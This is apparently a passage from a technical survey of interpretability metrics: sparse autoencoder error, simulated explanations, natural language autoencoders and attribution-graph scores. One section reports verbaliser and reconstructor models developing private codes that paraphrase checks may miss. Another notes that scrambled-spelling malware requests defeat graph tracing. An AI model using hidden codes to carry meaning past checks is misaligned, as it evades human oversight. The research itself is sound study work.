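To test this, they trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The SAE for linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for nonlinear error, and the explanations of its latents scored about five percentage points higher. The differences are modest, so they support the distinction but don't show that nonlinear error contains no features. Both kinds of error also raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

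Shi and colleagues quote the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. With n latents, the unexplained fraction of variance is

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

| Latents | FVE from the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.69 |
| 131,072 | 0.75 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.78 |
| 1 billion | 0.81 |
| No limit | 0.81 |

On this curve, going from a million latents to a billion would gain only three percentage points. The last two rows are extrapolations. The constant 0.186 describes SAEs trained one way at one sparsity level, so another method might capture some of that 18.6% of the activations.

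Gao and colleagues also needed a constant to fit their results, and suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise. They trained SAEs on artificial Gaussian noise. Doubling the number of latents reduced the error by about 3% on noise and about 16% on GPT-2 activations, according to the exponents that Shi and colleagues report. A small amount of noise in real activations would therefore flatten the error curve for large SAEs.

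Features that don't fit the SAE's assumptions could also contribute to its error. An SAE reconstructs activations by adding up directions, but a model can represent some quantities, such as the number of characters in a line of text, along a curve. The SAE then needs many latents to approximate the curve. Shi and colleagues note that this alone does not imply a permanent error, because enough latents could approximate the curve closely.

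Choosing the active latents better has helped only slightly. Engels and colleagues kept an SAE's directions but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best combination of them for each token. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left nonlinear error almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model could predict up to about 10% of the total error.

Training on a narrower subject has had a larger effect. The medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues explained more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and a linear regression could predict less of the error they left. This fits the idea that a general SAE leaves out many features of any one subject because it has to divide its latents among all subjects. But nobody has shown that most of the error a regression can predict consists of features a person could interpret.

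### Good reconstruction with most features missing

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's true features to compare with an SAE's latents, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each sample was the sum of about 20 features of varying strength. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so their size and sparsity matched the data.

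In the more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about one sample in 316,000 to one in 16. For each true feature f, the recovery score was the highest cosine similarity with the direction d of any latent:

recovery = maximum over latents of (f · d) / (‖f‖ ‖d‖)

All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

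The range of frequencies largely explains how this can happen. Korznikov and colleagues spread the features evenly over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most frequent fraction q of them accounts for a share of all firings of about

1 − 10^(−4.3q)

The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of firings, and the rarest half for less than 1%. Since the features have similar strengths when they fire, their shares of the variance are about the same as their shares of firings. An SAE can therefore explain more than half of the variance by recovering only the most frequent 8%, and missing the rarest half adds almost nothing to its error. Its other latents can reduce the error further without matching true features, as long as they point in roughly the right direction.

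The failure depends partly on the design of the SAE, as well as on feature frequency. In a simpler version where every feature was equally frequent, the same three designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet BatchTopK had only three features with a recovery score above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%. A high FVE therefore doesn't show whether an SAE has recovered the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because it allows exactly the same number of active latents on every sample, which leaves fewer alternative solutions.

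Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case of the same problem, in which an SAE has unlimited latents and only one fires at a time. Such an SAE could have a latent for every possible activation vector, which would give it perfect reconstruction and maximum sparsity but no information about the model's features.

The artificial features fire independently, unlike real ones, which often fire together. *SynthSAEBench* is closer to a real model in this respect. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature fires only when a more general one does.

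Chanin used this benchmark to check other SAE scores, and paired each latent with a different true feature so that one latent could not match several. One common test measures how well a single latent identifies a known feature. Shi and colleagues report accuracy above 99% on that test for SAEs whose average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test was too easy to distinguish them.

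A latent can also have the right direction but fail to fire when its feature is present. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial test by Bal with 22 features, each matched in direction by an SAE latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, two of the matching latents never fired when their feature was present, and in a degraded SAE, up to 17 never fired. *SynthSAEBench* therefore also uses F1 to score whether latents fire at the right times.

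Models trained on board games allow a similar check on real activations, because the state of the board is known. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 8,192 latents captured the board better than SAEs with 4,096, although the usual scores, which don't use the board, did not differ clearly between the two sizes. Gated SAEs also recovered more of the loss than another type that captured the board at least as well.

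### Whether a known concept has a latent

Researchers can list concepts that a large language model has demonstrably learned, then check whether each has a latent. Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet by giving it phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. An explanation about physicists of the mid-20th century would fail, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

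Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. In the SAE with 34 million latents, only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent.

Whether a concept had a latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data. This overcounts some words, such as "lead". For an SAE with N live latents, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below

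1 / N

The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so the halfway point was slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. The same rule fitted all three SAEs and was similar across categories.

If the rule continues to hold, finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as the largest SAE had. Templeton and colleagues expect the necessary training data to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute depends on latents multiplied by data, so it would rise by a factor of nearly 7,000. Gao and colleagues found that the data needed grew more slowly than the number of latents, but they point out that this can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would have almost no examples to learn from.

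A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together specify New York City. For concepts represented this way, explanations of single latents would be accurate but incomplete. The test therefore measures how complete the list of explained latents is.

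Gao and colleagues used a test that takes less compute and needs no explanations. They collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, and measured how well the best single latent predicted the labels in each. Results generally improved as SAEs grew. But both tests cover only concepts that researchers thought to include, and these are likely to be more common than average.

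Rare concepts have almost no influence on FVE or loss recovered, so an SAE could entirely miss a concept that appears once in a billion tokens without noticeably changing either figure. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that rare features may be the vast majority. The largest SAE had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in those neighbourhoods. Assuming at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, Olah estimates that the model has at least 100 times as many features as the SAE found.

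Olah calls these undiscovered features "dark matter". Engels and colleagues use the same term for unexplained variance, which is a different quantity because a vast number of rare features can account for very little variance. Olah adds that features below some frequency may be impossible to find without much more efficient methods. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs of 2025 have at most about a million latents, so if the same rule applies to them, they will usually have no separate latent for a concept mentioned much less than once per million tokens.

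## Putting the explanations in place of the activations

Fraction of variance explained and loss recovered both use the latents' true activations, so an SAE would get the same figures even if all its explanations were wrong. A more direct test replaces the true activations with predictions, which a simulator makes from each latent's explanation and the text so far. The decoder turns these predictions into a vector, which replaces the real one in the running model. If the explanations are accurate and complete, the model should predict text about as well as before.

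Atkinson and Feucht explain how Bills and colleagues tested this in 2023, one neuron at a time. Bills's team replaced a neuron's activations with the ones simulated from its explanation, then compared the model's outputs with and without the replacement. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Replacing a whole layer is harder, because the errors in thousands of units add up.

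In the same year, Bricken and colleagues considered replacing all the activations in a layer, but the simulator would have to run once for every latent at every token. For 100,000 latents and a single text of 4,096 tokens, that makes about 410 million predictions. They estimated the cost at $12,500 to $25,000, or three to six thousandths of a cent per prediction. A proper test would need many texts. Cheaper explanations would save little, because each latent needs only one explanation but a simulation at every token.

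### One layer of Pythia in plain English

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran the test on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. They first trained a transcoder on the layer's MLP, whose input is x:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The encoder W₁ computes a value for each of 32,768 latents, TopK keeps the 32 largest values, and W₂ is the decoder. The term W_skip x is a linear shortcut from input to output, and no explanation covers it.

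A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each latent. Llama 3 8B then received an explanation and a text, and rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the text's last token fitted the explanation. Paulo and Belrose averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability Llama gave it. They did this for every latent on one token from each of 10,000 texts, which took about 327 million predictions.

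The raw predictions were badly calibrated, with high activations far more common than in reality. To correct this, Paulo and Belrose used quantile normalisation, which keeps the order of a latent's predictions but changes their values to match the distribution of its true activations. A prediction p becomes

a = F_true⁻¹(F_pred(p))

where F_pred(p) is the share of the latent's predictions at or below p, and F_true⁻¹ gives the true activation at the same point in the order. If a latent really fires on one token in 1,000, only the highest-rated one in 1,000 of its predictions stays above zero. The true distributions came from 10 million tokens.

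Paulo and Belrose compared the resulting losses with those of Pythia checkpoints saved partway through training.

| What replaces the layer's MLP | Share of the training data that gives a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its true activations | 25% |
| Transcoder with all activations simulated and normalised | 10% to 15% |
| Zeros | about the same as the row above |
| Transcoder with all activations simulated, without normalisation | almost none |

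The model did about as badly with every latent simulated as with the layer's output set to zero. A simulator that ignored the explanations and always predicted zero would have done almost as well. Paulo and Belrose got similar results on 1,000 texts with an SAE on the residual stream. Even with its true activations, that SAE lowered the model's performance to that of a checkpoint trained on about 10% of the data.

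They also tried replacing only some of the latents and keeping the true activations of the others. When they chose the latents with the highest detection scores, simulating them was only slightly better than setting them to zero, whatever share they replaced. When they chose latents at random, simulating them was worse than setting them to zero. Detection scores therefore did identify the better explanations, but even those were barely useful as replacements.

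### Why 99% specificity is not enough

An explanation of a rare latent can have high specificity and still produce mostly false positives. Replacing a layer multiplies this problem, because the false positives of all the latents end up in the same vector. With n latents, k of them truly active, and specificity c, the expected number of false activations per token is

(1 − c)(n − k)

In the Pythia transcoder, 32,736 latents are inactive on each token. With 99% specificity, about 327 of them would be wrongly marked active, ten times the number of latents that really are active. Paulo and Belrose measured a specificity of about 80%, which gives roughly 6,500 false activations, or 200 times the true number.

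Keeping only the 32 strongest predictions doesn't solve the problem. If the simulator correctly marks 26 of the 32 active latents but rates them no higher than the 6,500 it marks wrongly, the 32 predictions kept would include an active latent only about once every eight tokens on average.

Quantile normalisation removes most of the false activations, but it also sets many correct ones to zero. A simplified calculation shows why the result can be no better than zeros. Suppose that the simulator now predicts the right number of active latents and that a share s of its predictions are correct. For every latent it misses, it adds a false one. If all active latents are equally strong and their directions are at right angles, the squared error, compared with the error from using zeros, is

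2(1 − s)

More than half of the predicted latents must be correct for the error to be lower than with zeros. At 40% correct, the error is 1.2 times as large as with zeros, even though the predictions are hundreds of times better than chance.

The error in this example comes partly from making uncertain predictions at full strength. If the simulator multiplied each prediction by s, the relative error would be 1 − s², or 0.84 at 40% correct, and the same explanations would beat zeros. So when explanations fail to beat zeros, that is weak evidence that they contain no information, but good evidence that they lose most of what the layer does.

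Paulo and Belrose found that the rewritten model did better than with zeros when they calibrated the predictions to the true activations on the test texts, instead of those on the 10 million tokens. This calibration used information about the test texts that the explanations don't contain, so it isn't a fair test of the explanations.

The results also depended on the number of texts, and were much worse with only 1,000. An average latent fires on one token in 1,024, or about ten times in 10,000 texts, so its normalisation depends on very few examples. Paulo and Belrose expect that 100,000 texts would let the rewritten model beat zeros without the extra information, but they could not run the 3.3 billion predictions needed to check.

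### Larger models and better explainers

No one seems to have published the same test on a larger model. SAEs for larger models usually have more latents, which fire more rarely, so their explanations need to be more specific. The last column below gives the specificity at which there would be as many false activations as true ones.

| Latents | Active per token | False activations at 99% specificity | Specificity needed |
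|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 (Pythia transcoder) | 32 | 327 | 99.90% |
| 73,728 (Gemma-2-2B SAE) | 160 | 736 | 99.78% |
| 33.6 million (largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE) | up to 300 | 336,000 | 99.9991% |
| 1 billion (invented) | 300 | 10 million | 99.99997% |

The last row is hypothetical, but OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* suggests that a full map of a frontier model's concepts may need billions or trillions of features. More latents also require more predictions. Simulating a GPT-4 SAE with 16 million latents on 10,000 tokens would take 160 billion predictions, nearly 500 times as many as Paulo and Belrose made.

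However, Llama 3 8B is a weak simulator by current standards, and explanations have improved. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports simulation scores for 1,550 latents in Llama-3.1-8B. Activations simulated from the existing explanations, which served as the reference answers in training, had an average correlation of 0.433 with the true activations. Some of the models trained to write explanations scored higher. A correlation of 0.433 corresponds to about 19% of the variance in a latent's activations, so simulating all the latents at this level would still leave out a great deal.

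The 73% figure from Tigges and colleagues is the most encouraging result for newer explainers, and it comes from a much larger model than Pythia. But it concerns single neurons, so it doesn't measure how errors add up when a simulator replaces every unit in a layer at once.

For the Pythia transcoder, the false positive rate would have to fall from about 20% to 0.1% just for false activations to be no more common than true ones. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar latents, so that its explanations capture the differences between them.

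### Describing a whole activation vector

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this problem because they don't divide an activation into latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, describes an activation vector in four or five short passages, and the other, the reconstructor, rebuilds the vector from those passages.

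The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's vector. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one under study. It processes the text, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

Training starts with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model might be thinking about at a given point in a text. Both copies learn to match these summaries with real activations. This stage usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to a small reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns to reduce the same error. A penalty for moving too far from the original writing style helps keep the texts readable.

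The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

These figures leave out the length of the activation vectors, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every vector to a length of 1. If θ is the angle between an activation and its reconstruction, the squared error is

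2 − 2 cos θ

The variance is 1 − m², where m is the length of the average activation vector. For example, if m is 0.7 and the cosine is always 0.9, the error is 0.2, the variance is 0.51 and FVE is about 0.61.

An NLA's FVE is in one respect a harder test than an SAE's, because the reconstructor receives only text. But the reconstructor is a large language model, so it can fill in much that the text doesn't state. Each NLA also covers only one layer, here about two thirds of the way through the model.

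An NLA needs only one description per activation, rather than a prediction for every latent. It still takes a lot of compute, because each description takes about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

FVE compares vectors, so it doesn't measure how a reconstruction affects the running model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by having Opus 4.6 finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Its NLA descriptions suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the descriptions to mention a mouse, a house and cheese, then replaced the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text. This did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote. The same replacement consistently made Haiku 3.5 write "mouse" when the NLA covered the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

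A gentler intervention had more effect on Opus 4.6. The researchers converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, then added the difference between them to the true activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The descriptions therefore capture something that affects the model's output, but this test keeps the original activation, including everything the descriptions missed.

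### Why FVE is not the share of true content

An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the claims in an NLA's text are true, or that researchers understand 70% of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs often confabulate, meaning they make up details. Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. As FVE rose during training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same.

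Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They used a language model to split each description into claims and check each claim against the text that produced the activation. The text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims, and these claims took up more than half of the words in the descriptions.

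In one example from another NLA, the text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of the singer who performs as Jonn Hart. The description correctly focused on a person's real name, but gave it as "Kristopher Ellis" and then suggested other wrong names.

The descriptions were still informative. A language model given only a description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A claim that the text doesn't support may also be true of the model being explained, since that model can infer things the text doesn't state. This can't justify claims that contradict the text, unless the model misread it.

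When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three models, FVE rose together with an index of unsupported claims and writing faults, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. A rise in FVE therefore can't be used as a sign that the claims are becoming more accurate. The correlations don't prove that better reconstruction requires more confabulation, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other.

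Lek and colleagues cite an experiment showing that the accuracy of the text can matter very little. The experimenters trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Starting summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | Final FVE | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
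| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries almost caught up in FVE, although more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. One likely reason is that the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. In a side experiment, an NLA that started only from the summaries' final paragraphs, which concern the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The main experiment used a small model and relatively little data, and even the ordinary NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. Still, it shows that a high FVE is possible with almost no plausible claims.

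Some of an NLA's FVE could come from text that it repeats. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description at all. It reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA with access to the activations at 12 positions reached about 0.8, and its descriptions contained runs of about 11 tokens copied from the text. Measured from the text-only baseline, it recovered

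(0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 44%

of the remaining variance. The standard NLA copied much less, with runs of about three tokens. Still, the comparison suggests that an NLA's FVE needs a baseline of this kind, just as explanation scores need a random one.

### Gist, specific claims and private codes

If most of the details are wrong, the reconstructor must be relying on something else in the text. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. If the reconstruction depended on the claim, replacing it should make the reconstruction worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims.

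That figure is a lower bound, because the test misses many claims that matter. In a control using a topic known to be present in the activation, the test detected the topic only 28% of the time. If it detected ordinary claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small. Paraphrasing a description had little effect on the reconstruction, but masking its content words ruined it. The score therefore seems to depend mostly on the gist of a text.

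The activation may contain few of the details. Dingeto trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read information from it, and the probes recovered the gist about three times as well as specific facts. If the activation does contain few details, a verbaliser that has learned to write detailed passages would have to invent many of them.

Dingeto found a different failure in an artificial setting where the true content of each activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbaliser used false words that the reconstructor relied on. For instance, "mirror" might stand for a lamp. Between 53% and 89% of the coded claims affected the original reconstructor's output, compared with 8% to 23% for a reconstructor trained separately.

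Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor does not depend much on exact wording. This test would not necessarily catch the codes that Dingeto describes, because a paraphrase or translation would still contain "mirror" or its French equivalent.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that these problems follow from the purpose of the reconstruction test. A text only has to distinguish an activation from others for the activation to be rebuilt, and a false description can do that as well as a true one. Even a true description might leave out what the activation does in the model. They contrast the test with experiments that change an internal state and check whether the output changes as the explanation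 predicts.

The argument correctly limits what FVE can establish, but it applies less to the individual findings of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who checked their case studies by other methods. For example, Opus 4.6 sometimes switched to Russian during training, and the NLA's explanations suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This hypothesis led the team to supporting evidence in the training data, where some examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

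Other results show that the descriptions contain more than plausible guesses. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's age group, native language or historical period. It was usually more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that tests based on word analogies found compositional structure in how NLAs map activations to text. An NLA could also describe lightly fine-tuned versions of its model with little loss of FVE. These results support using NLAs to find information, but they don't show that any given claim in a description is trustworthy.

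### Attempts to make the descriptions more accurate

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average of left and right is zero, as is the average of all four. If μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the lowest expected squared error is

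2 − 2‖μ‖

This equals 2 with or without the word "horizontal", so the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy points roughly up and to the right, the word "horizontal" indicates that the correct direction is right. Training covers many noise levels and rewards the verbaliser when its text helps remove the noise. The table compares NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained with each kind of reward.

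| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | The same for Flow-NLA | Accuracy of text classification from descriptions, ordinary NLA | The same for Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced confabulation in all three models without making the descriptions much less informative, although predictions of how the model would respond got slightly worse in two of them. Most claims were still unsupported. The new reward doesn't measure whether claims are true either, so false wording that helps remove noise can still be rewarded.

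Bazzani and Mossing tried to improve both the verbaliser's input and its accuracy. Their improved NLA for Qwen3-8B receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted combination of activations from earlier in the text. For the last 50 training steps, a language model also rewards claims it can verify and penalises those it can show to be false. This stage made the claims substantially more accurate, but the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

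The timing of this supervision matters. When Bazzani and Mossing applied it throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly because its descriptions became vague. For example, it described a notice about a university's Korean programme as an "academic event or presentation announcement". A judge that scores only accuracy would favour such text, even though it gives less information about the activation.

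More training on reconstruction did not always help either. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, all the abilities improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a text's historical period and how the model might have solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. An NLA with a higher FVE can therefore be worse for some purposes.

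Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the NLA. It adds a training objective that makes chosen facts easy for a linear probe to read from the activations. In the artificial setting, new NLAs stated those facts correctly almost every time, the private codes disappeared, and the model's loss rose by only 0.001. On Pythia 160M, the NLA's claims about the chosen content were true only 44% to 46% of the time, though a control model scored close to zero. RECAP can make selected information easier to check, but it requires changing the model and deciding beforehand which facts matter.

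An independent probe can check claims about those selected facts, and the judge that Bazzani and Mossing use can check claims against the text. Neither can check most claims about what a model believes or intends. The judge ignores such claims, so its reward does not directly train the verbaliser to make them more accurate.

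## How much of a model's behaviour is explained

Reconstruction scores and explanation scores both concern a model's internal activity. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer needs another figure, which is the share of outputs that current methods can explain. We can call it behavioural coverage:

behavioural coverage = (prompts in a stated set whose explanation passes a stated test) / (all prompts in the set)

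The result depends on both the set of prompts and the test. The same explanation can pass on nearly every prompt under one test and on almost none under another.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives an example using GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The prompts combine 16 names, seven places and seven objects, allowing 23,520 different sentences. An SAE trained at a late layer had 15 latents that each fired much more strongly when one particular name was the right answer. An explanation based on these latents looks very good when judged by whether they respond to the correct name.

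The explanation does badly on a test of whether the latents are necessary. Removing one of them reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. With all 15 removed, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. The 15 latents accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, while the whole SAE accounted for 99.7%, so the rest of the activation probably carried enough information to identify the name.

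An explanation based on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, did better on a different causal test. Munigety copied the output of one head from a run with one pair of names into a run with another pair. This alone completely restored the original preference. So a researcher could report that this behaviour is almost fully explained or hardly explained at all, depending on which parts they study and which test they use.

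### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model's latents led to one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build these graphs from a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is

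ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

where a(k) holds the activations of the latents at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) is the decoder from layer k to layer ℓ.

Substituting these reconstructions for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. Running this model is a harder test than measuring loss recovered at a single layer, because errors build up from layer to layer. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement with 10 million latents gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

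That 50% depends on how Ameisen and colleagues chose the prompts. To leave out trivial predictions, they kept only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Suppose half of the model's correct predictions have confidence of 80% or more, and the replacement model matches the original on 95% of those. It would then match the original on about 73% of all correct predictions, with no change to the transcoder.

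The figure may also be lower for a more capable model. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

To study a single prompt, researchers correct the replacement model by adding back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is good. It is more useful to ask how much of the output depends on the corrections.

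The attribution graph answers this by including the corrections as error nodes. Its other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the likely output tokens. The strength of the link from latent s to latent t is

a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the weight of all the direct routes between them. Error nodes have no inputs, so anyone tracing an output back through the graph has to stop when they reach one.

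### Scoring a graph

To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each link, ignoring its sign, and scale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled links, the influence over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from tokens or latents, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more, so a node still adds to this score if some of its input comes from error nodes.

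In a very small invented graph, the output gets 20% of its input from a token, 60% from a latent and 20% from an error node. The latent gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50

The output node has a weight of 1 and 80% of its input is accounted for. The latent has a weight of 0.6 and 50% of its input is accounted for. The completeness score is therefore

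(1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 1.6 = 0.69

The completeness and replacement scores for a real graph can also be far apart. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, the completeness score was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

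Path length can explain most of this difference. If a share c of the input is accounted for at each step, about cⁿ is still accounted for after n steps. On another prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary transcoders. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

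Shorter paths raise the score, but they may leave out steps that the model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from ordinary transcoders had a chain of seven steps, all of them latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph reduced the chain to latents in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model uses the longer chain, the higher-scoring graph describes the model less accurately.

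Matching the model's output more closely does not guarantee a better replacement score either. In a later review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations describe an attempt to improve transcoders for GPT-2 by training them to match the model's predictions. The divergence between GPT-2's predictions and the replacement model's fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. They add that in many graphs, error nodes still prevent researchers from tracing the important steps.

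### What a high graph score can miss

Both scores count every latent as explained, even if nobody can say what it represents. Suppose that latents with good explanations carry 90% of the influence that passes through latents at each step. A path of 2.3 steps passes through 1.3 latents on average, so the replacement score of 0.61 would fall to about

0.61 × 0.9^1.3 = 0.53

Even a plausible label can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled the latents that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition from examples in ordinary text. When they checked these latents against every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, they found that they had mislabelled several. For instance, they had thought that one latent represented any sum ending in 5, but it was specific to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be more common for subjects where nobody can list all the cases.

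The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns, because the method holds them fixed. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the word that followed the first "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter of the correct option, but didn't show how the model determined that the option was correct. Graphs like these could in principle have no error nodes and still omit the most important step.

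When a prompt is unusual, the graph can consist mostly of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, for malicious software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. This is a serious limitation for safety work because people who try to get round a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

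Researchers also simplify a graph by removing the least influential nodes before they read it. The table shows the effect for a prompt that the model completes with the end of an acronym. Removed nodes count as errors.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in papers are usually even simpler, because the researchers group similar latents and show only the most interesting groups. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as latents that activate when a prompt is about maths. A score for the full graph is therefore weak evidence of how much of the output the published diagram explains.

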